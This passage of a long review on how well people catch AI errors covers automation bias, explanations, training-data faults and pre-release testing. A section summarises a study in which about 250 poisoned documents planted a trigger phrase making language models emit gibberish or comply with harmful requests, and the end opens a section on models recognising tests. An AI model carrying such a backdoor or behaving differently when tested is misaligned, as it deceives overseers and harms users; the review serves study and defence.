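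Harmful switches were as frequent with the ten-second limit as without it (19 in each case). But with the limit, the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19. Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the model, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer.

### Whether expertise and training protect

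Experience helps, but how much depends on the task. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of practice moved less towards the model's estimate. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs.

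In the intensive-care simulation, senior physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and juniors stopped 79%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and seniors in 28%. When those requests are counted, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Junior doctors may be as safe as senior ones if they know when to ask for help and a colleague is available to give it. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then argued for the AI's recommendation, following a script. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through.

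Training people about AI is a popular remedy, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model, ChatGPT-4o according to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and put serious errors into the model's advice to them on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the half who received unaltered advice. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make people immune to wrong advice. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating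 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead tests a prompt to scrutinise the advice.

The most encouraging result comes from the military. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received randomly right or wrong advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

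In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted.

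Reading these figures as catch rates of 92% and 82% is probably too generous. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with algorithmic advice. In that case, some participants would have been wrong from the start and had no right answer to give up. The same doubt applies to the finding that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, since someone who was already right and kept the answer may have been counted as rejecting it. The cadets' advantage probably holds, because they were much more accurate in practice and so had more right answers to give up.

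It is unclear what gave the cadets that advantage. Members of the public took the survey in nine countries in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also had military training, knew more about AI and had chosen an army career. Within the combined sample, neither knowledge of AI nor experience with it predicted who followed wrong advice.

People's attitudes towards AI may matter more than their knowledge in catching its errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, as Lijo's model would predict when finding an error creates extra work.

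### Advice that is usually right

These experiments concentrate on cases where the system fails. One objection is that a hospital or agency should care about all its cases, and that advice which is usually right can improve overall results even if people accept every error. The evidence for this is strong. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI support.

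By a rough calculation from the nursing figures, the predictions would help on average until somewhere between 31% and 41% of them were misleading, and few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong so often. This assumes that every prediction is either as good as the best ones or as bad as the worst ones.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the objection on a broader footing. They measure effects with Hedges' g, which makes results comparable across tasks with different scales:

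**g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary within the groups. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate the difference. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The same researchers then built a system in which AI agents find studies, read them and extract the numbers. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports the system's results as of October 2026, from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set.

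| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53, from 1,955 effects |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23, from 370 effects | g = −0.35, from 171 effects |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2026 analysis, the first finding is more secure than the second, which rests on fewer than a tenth as many effects because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Those that did may not be typical. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average is a good guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or agency. Humans checked the AI agents' work in the 2026 analysis on only 30 papers at each stage.

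In a trial with 50 physicians, also in Sánchez's review, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases. Physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

### What the averages imply for the catch rate

At first sight the negative figure seems to mean that people catch few errors. It could equally mean that they overrule too many correct outputs. Where there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of a person who reviews a system's outputs is

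**(1 − e) × (1 − w) + e × d**

where e is the error rate, d the catch rate and w the share of right outputs that the person wrongly overrules. The person improves on the system alone only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × w. With an error rate of 10%, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the rate of wrong overruling. With an error rate of 1%, it has to be more than 99 times as high.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an example in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The 69% could result from people catching none of the AI's errors and overruling about 5% of its right answers, or from catching half of its errors and overruling 24% of its right answers. Pooled accuracy alone therefore doesn't show what share of the AI's errors people caught.

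In a similar task with photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. This fits the general pattern in the 2024 analysis, in which the combination outperformed both when people were better alone (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If they are right, human review will add least accuracy where the AI outperforms people, which is where organisations have the strongest reason to buy it.

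But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. At those rates, their review would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 26% of the recommendations were unsafe. If letting an unsafe dose through does 100 times as much harm as needlessly stopping a safe one, review reduces total harm once more than about 0.35% are unsafe. The second calculation is usually the relevant one in high-stakes decisions, so a reviewer can be worth having even when the system alone would be more accurate.

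### From planted errors to real ones

These catch rates cannot be used directly in the formula for harm, because the advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than that of most systems in use. It was wrong in 30% of the mammography test cases, a third of the intensive-care cases and half of the written cases given to the misled physicians. People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. For this reason, the laboratory catch rates are probably higher than those in actual use.

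The researchers also decided how visible the errors would be. A BI-RADS category one step away from the right one may be harder to reject than an absurd dose, so the share of errors that participants caught depends partly on which errors the researchers chose. Only experiments with a working model, such as those by Rosbach and colleagues and by Cusacovich and colleagues, avoid this problem, but they recorded so few changes from a right answer to a wrong one that their estimates are imprecise.

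Many of the tools were fake, but this probably matters less. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Participants in the aircraft task also responded in almost the same way to the algorithm and the analyst. People seem to react to the advice itself, whatever its source, so replacing the software with a confident colleague would bring back much of the same problem.

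Experiments without real consequences could understate or overstate how carefully people check advice. Someone who might kill a patient or face a lawsuit may check more carefully than a volunteer, but a volunteer has only one task, no interruptions and a suspicion that the researchers are hiding something. Evidence from actual care is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs. This implies that clinicians caught roughly 75% of the errors, which they could check by looking at the tracing.

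## Experiments on showing users how the system decides

In most experiments, explaining a system's output to people has not helped them catch more of its errors, and has often made them agree with the system more. The exceptions are explanations that make the answer itself easier to check. Explanations should help if reviewers miss errors because they cannot see how a system reached its output, and US regulators have put some hope in this. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

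### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues tested the regulators' idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians reviewed online descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. They used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

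The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model that scored each disease from 0 to 100. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased version gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over, and another gave high heart-failure scores to patients with obesity. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which appeared whenever a score reached 50, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. Each explanation was a heat map laid over the X-ray, with colours marking the areas that most influenced the score.

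Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased model was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped somewhat, but they probably did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. With the biased model, clinicians chose the right treatment 55.1% of the time whether or not they saw heat maps, compared with 70.3% without AI.

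The heat maps did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one that highlights bones, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. The model was responding to bone density and other signs of age. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team thought the explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

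The trial did not establish why the clinicians failed to do so, but the researchers suggest some reasons. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports, and someone who doesn't know this may not see bright ribs as a warning. Clinicians may also need more training with such explanations, and pictures may be a poor way to show what a model is doing. None of the participants were radiologists, who have more practice with X-rays, but radiologists would not usually make the treatment decisions either.

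Even a clinician who understood the heat map would have learned only that the score was unreliable. The bright ribs don't show whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician would still have had to make the diagnosis from scratch, with a misleading number already in mind. And because no heat map appeared below a score of 50, a wrongly low score came with no explanation.

### People often skip the explanation

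Explanations can't help users who don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. To test attention, the researchers hid inside one explanation an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

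The test was hard to pass because it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the choice every participant had already made, so they had little reason to read on. But people also moved on within five seconds in 44.8% of all cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If this carries over to real work, explanations will get the least attention when the reviewer and the system have made the same mistake.

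Participants still improved, from 65.5% correct to 72.3%, close to the AI's accuracy of 73%. Anyone who follows a fairly accurate system without reading its reasons will be right almost as often as the system is, but won't catch its errors.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Accuracy can therefore rise without people catching any more errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants judged whether each car's asking price was reasonable, given its photographs and specifications. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Separately, some saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

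| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled (catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly increased agreement with correct advice. Participants also caught slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points. But participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted everything, so anything that made them agree more often would have raised their scores. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate verdicts was right only 66.9% of the time. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no added benefit from explanations over predictions alone.

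When the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same AI model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference to the catch rate, so participants did not use the conflict as a warning.

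Per 100 cars, the separate verdicts led people to accept about 3.7 more pieces of correct advice but miss about 1.5 more errors. Showing them would therefore do more harm than good if missing an error were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as overruling correct advice. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time and people behaved the same way, that threshold would be about 80 times.

### People who saw the formula missed larger errors

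Heat maps and written reasons explain only part of a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) instead tested showing people the whole model. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. One version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some participants saw the formula.

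People who saw the two-input formula understood it well enough to get better at guessing what the model would predict, but this did not help them catch its mistakes. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the formula's price was far too high, and people who could see the formula corrected it less than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with prices typical of the whole country had the same result.

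The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, the intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe advice had also committed to a dose first.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they told half the participants that the unusual apartments had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got this warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

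Writing such a warning requires knowing where the model fails. The researchers knew because they had read the formula and noticed how much weight it gave to bathrooms. The visible formula therefore helped specialists who studied the model in advance, even though it hindered the people using it case by case. If a model were too complex to read, a hospital would need another way to recognise unusual patients, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this.

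### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. In their account, people choose between accepting the AI's suggestion, which takes no effort, and engaging with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking much easier than solving.

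Five studies with a total of 731 participants tested when people accept an AI's wrong suggestions. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

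When the researchers wrote out the same route as directions ("left, left, up"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, as expected if they were weighing effort against reward.

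This fits Lijo's model of checking. If an explanation cut the average time needed to find an error from five minutes to one, checking would save time at error rates above 0.17% instead of 0.85%.

People can be certain that a maze solution is right if the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Most high-stakes decisions can't be checked this way. For example, a heat map can't prove that a patient has pneumonia. The researchers also drew the explanations themselves and made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw.

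*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit in a more realistic task. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

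The researchers' figures give little support to the idea that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning went along with 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Without it, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The study included too few wrong diagnoses to determine whether reasoning helps radiologists catch them.

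### Information about the case or about the model

To reconcile these results, Mishra and colleagues propose that explaining how the system reached its answer gives people no evidence about the case. For example, a buyer who learns why the AI rated a price as fair has learned nothing new about the car. On this view, information about the case, but not about the model, should help people catch errors.

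The apartment experiments are the closest to a direct test of this idea, and they support it. The formula, which gave people information about the model, made them worse at correcting large errors, while the warning, which gave them information about the case, made them better. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and the warning also told them where to look.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) offer weaker support from fact-checking. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, along with the two documents behind each verdict. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. They said they based their decisions on the documents more often than on anything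 else. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment doesn't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

Other results contradict the simple version of the idea. In the nursing experiment by Morey and colleagues, adding notes on vital signs made no significant difference, even though the notes were information about the case. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each went along with the wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. In the mazes, the highlighted line and the written directions contained the same information, but only the line helped.

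How easily users can check the answer explains more of these results. The highlighted line let people spot a flaw faster than they could solve the maze. The nurses' notes pointed to the right measurements, but no single measurement shows whether a patient will get worse. Information about the model usually doesn't help users check the answer because it seldom shows whether the answer is right, but information about the case doesn't always help either.

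A benefits agency could apply this by having its software show the income figure it used next to the payslip the figure came from. A caseworker could then spot a misread number in seconds without knowing anything else about how the software works. A list of the factors that contributed most to a fraud score would give the caseworker nothing to compare with the facts.

Some predictions can't be checked when they are made. However clearly the software explains its prediction, nobody can confirm on the day of a bail hearing that a defendant will reoffend. People have to find errors in such predictions by comparing many past outputs with what later happened. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to make this the general rule, so that users' trust rests on experts certifying how well a system performs rather than on after-the-fact explanations. Jabbour drew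 a similar lesson from the *JAMA* trial, calling for developers to look for biased behaviour before clinicians start using a model.

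## Experiments on training data and on tests before release

Bad data can lead to wrong decisions in at least four ways. Developers may train a model to predict the wrong thing, the model may rely on an irrelevant clue, the inputs may contain the answer the model is supposed to predict, or someone may have planted false records. Jabbour advises looking for such faults before release, but this is hard because the test data often share the fault or never trigger it.

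### Health costs in place of health needs

A model learns to predict a label, which is the outcome recorded for each past case. If the label measures the wrong thing, the model can predict it accurately and still make bad decisions.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. Patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically. For others above the 55th percentile, the software alerted their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the software was trained to predict each patient's medical costs.

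Cost is an imperfect stand-in for illness. Sicker people usually receive more care, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. The model reproduced this difference even though race was not among its inputs. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8.

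Comparing the predictions with the label would not have revealed the problem. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the software predicted costs about equally well for both. External validation at another hospital would probably have missed it too if it also measured costs.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, so training new models is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict flare-ups of chronic illness. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked highest by the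 cost model and 26.7% of those ranked highest by the illness model. The illness model was less useful to health systems that want to save money, because its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible. Doctors saw patients one at a time, and this kind of bias is visible only in averages.

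### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can also predict the right label by relying on a shortcut, a clue that goes with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar model from similar data. The X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the others came from a single American hospital. The model could therefore identify infected patients from any consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

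The model did well on held-out images from the same sources, but it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the side markers and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the model's output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Heat maps did not stop clinicians in the *JAMA* trial from following a biased model, but here they helped specialists who were looking for a fault and could edit the images to test their suspicions.

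Testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. The model also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data too, so some of its performance on the external test may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the model's performance.

Later research suggests that careful collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast. The models detected both in a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts. Adding more data does not necessarily help, according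 to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which also reports that shortcuts affect models for other diseases.

### When the answer leaks into the inputs

Leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contain information that it would not have in real use, which makes the model look better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included blood-pressure drugs. Such a model can do very well on past records because doctors have already diagnosed the patients who take these drugs. Patients with undiagnosed high blood pressure don't take them, so the model would tend to miss the people it was supposed to find.

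Other forms of leakage are harder to notice. Researchers may put images of the same patient in both the training and test data. They may also fill in missing values before separating the two sets, which lets test records influence the training records.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that reported leakage in their own field. These papers identified 294 affected studies. That count is a minimum, and it cannot give a rate because the sample is not representative.

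Kapoor and Narayanan re-analyzed civil-war forecasts from 12 papers that shared their complete data and code. Four of the papers claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and no errors in the other eight. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better than the simple ones in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models' lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

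An agency that relied on the original figures would have accepted a more opaque model for almost no gain in accuracy. Leakage can also lower the catch rate, because reviewers who trust an inflated test result may check less, as in Lijo's model.

### False and malicious records

Attackers can tamper with language models because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt.

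For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They added documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

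The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The number of documents needed may therefore differ for other faults and larger models. In a separate experiment on a later stage of training, a hidden phrase made the model comply with harmful requests, and the number of documents again mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened one such fault.

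Ordinary tests would probably miss a fault of this kind because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Tests can also miss false information that has no hidden trigger. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that medical models trained on false samples scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

These results affect how developers should judge a filter. Removing 99% of malicious documents sounds impressive, but what matters is how many remain.

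### Filtering for accuracy

Filtering can remove individual records, such as those of a patient who appears in both the training and test data, or one that lists a pulse no living person could have. It can't fix a poor choice of label. The cost records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could all have been correct, in which case a filter would have had nothing to remove.

For language models, even filtering for general quality may be unnecessary. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filters on web text and concluded that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter. Developers usually discard low-quality text, but this also leaves the model with less to learn from. The finding applies to models trained on web text with plenty of computing power, so it offers little reassurance to a hospital with a few thousand records. Random junk is also less dangerous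 than an error that always skews the data in the same direction.

Filters can also remove records of the people who most need to be represented in the training data. In the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients averaged more chronic illnesses than White patients (1.9 versus 1.2) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 versus 4.9). A developer who dropped patients with few visits because their records were thin would probably remove a larger share of Black patients than of White patients. If the data include each person's group, the developer could detect this with little effort by counting the removed records by group.

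Removing difficult cases can also distort the test. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that used machine learning to predict autism but left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the reported accuracy was probably higher than a clinic would get.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some developers instead filter training data to keep a language model from learning things that could help someone cause serious harm. The records they remove may be accurate. The filter succeeds if the model becomes worse at the targeted subject, but the model may also lose other knowledge or abilities.

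O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could be misused. The models trained without these documents did much worse on questions about that subject and about as well on tests of general knowledge. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

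The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering by keyword alone removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. When a small model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, the share removed fell to 5.0%.

Much of what a filter removes may be harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the example of a filter that caught 98% of the targeted documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't measure. They also cite research on cultural biases in filters for harmful content.

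A more precise filter reduces this side effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and measured how well the models predicted medical text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted this text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The effect grew with model size.

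Researchers disagree about how long such ignorance lasts. *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine, reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after further training on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This doesn't directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because they tested whether models could answer questions, while *DETER* measured how well they predicted text. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges O'Brien and colleagues' explanation. Without removing any data, its experiments made an unfiltered model relearn more slowly than a filtered one, so missing information may not be the only source of the resistance.

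Even if a model never learns dangerous information, it can still use that information when a search or a user supplies it. Filtering also seems to work less well on general behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on text filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model can learn a precise fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up a general tendency without precise knowledge.

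Most systems that score patients, claimants or defendants contain no dangerous knowledge to remove, so their developers have more to gain from checking the label and where the records came from.

### Tests that ask only about the expected hazard

A model trained on good data can pass its tests and still fail in use if the tests are too narrow. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When asked to report everything important, four language models mentioned the dangerous finding in nearly every case. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, doing worst. They still completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that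 scored only the nodule work-up would have missed the problem.

More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding at least 83% of the time even with narrow instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at most 9% of the time. GPT-5 never did, though it gave few usable answers. With differences this large, a good result for one model does not mean another will do well.

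In the strictest version of the experiment, Shin told the models to report only the nodule, so the first four were following instructions when they mentioned nothing else. But a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule does not forbid mentioning an emergency, and most doctors would want to know about one. People have a similar weakness. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into scans, and 83% of radiologists searching them for nodules failed to report it. A human reviewer with the same narrow question in mind may therefore miss the same things as the model.

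Shin's written descriptions stated every finding, and language models judged the answers, so the rates may differ for real scans. A pilot with real X-rays showed similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often to give a reliable figure.

Developers can test for this problem by running the same cases with a narrow and an open instruction and counting what the narrow one leaves out. They can also add a second model to look for omissions. In Shin's experiment, this check recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases that had one, but raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases that did not. Twenty-four cases are too few to establish either rate precisely, but if these rates held and 1% of 10,000 scans contained a second dangerous finding, the check would raise 100 true alerts and about 1,240 false ones. A hospital would need to know how quickly its radiologists could dismiss a false alert before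 deciding whether to use the check.

### Models that can recognise a test

Testing before release relies on the system treating real cases as it treated the test cases. A fixed formula such as eCARTv5 gives the same score for the same inputs whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may detect signs in the text that it is being tested.

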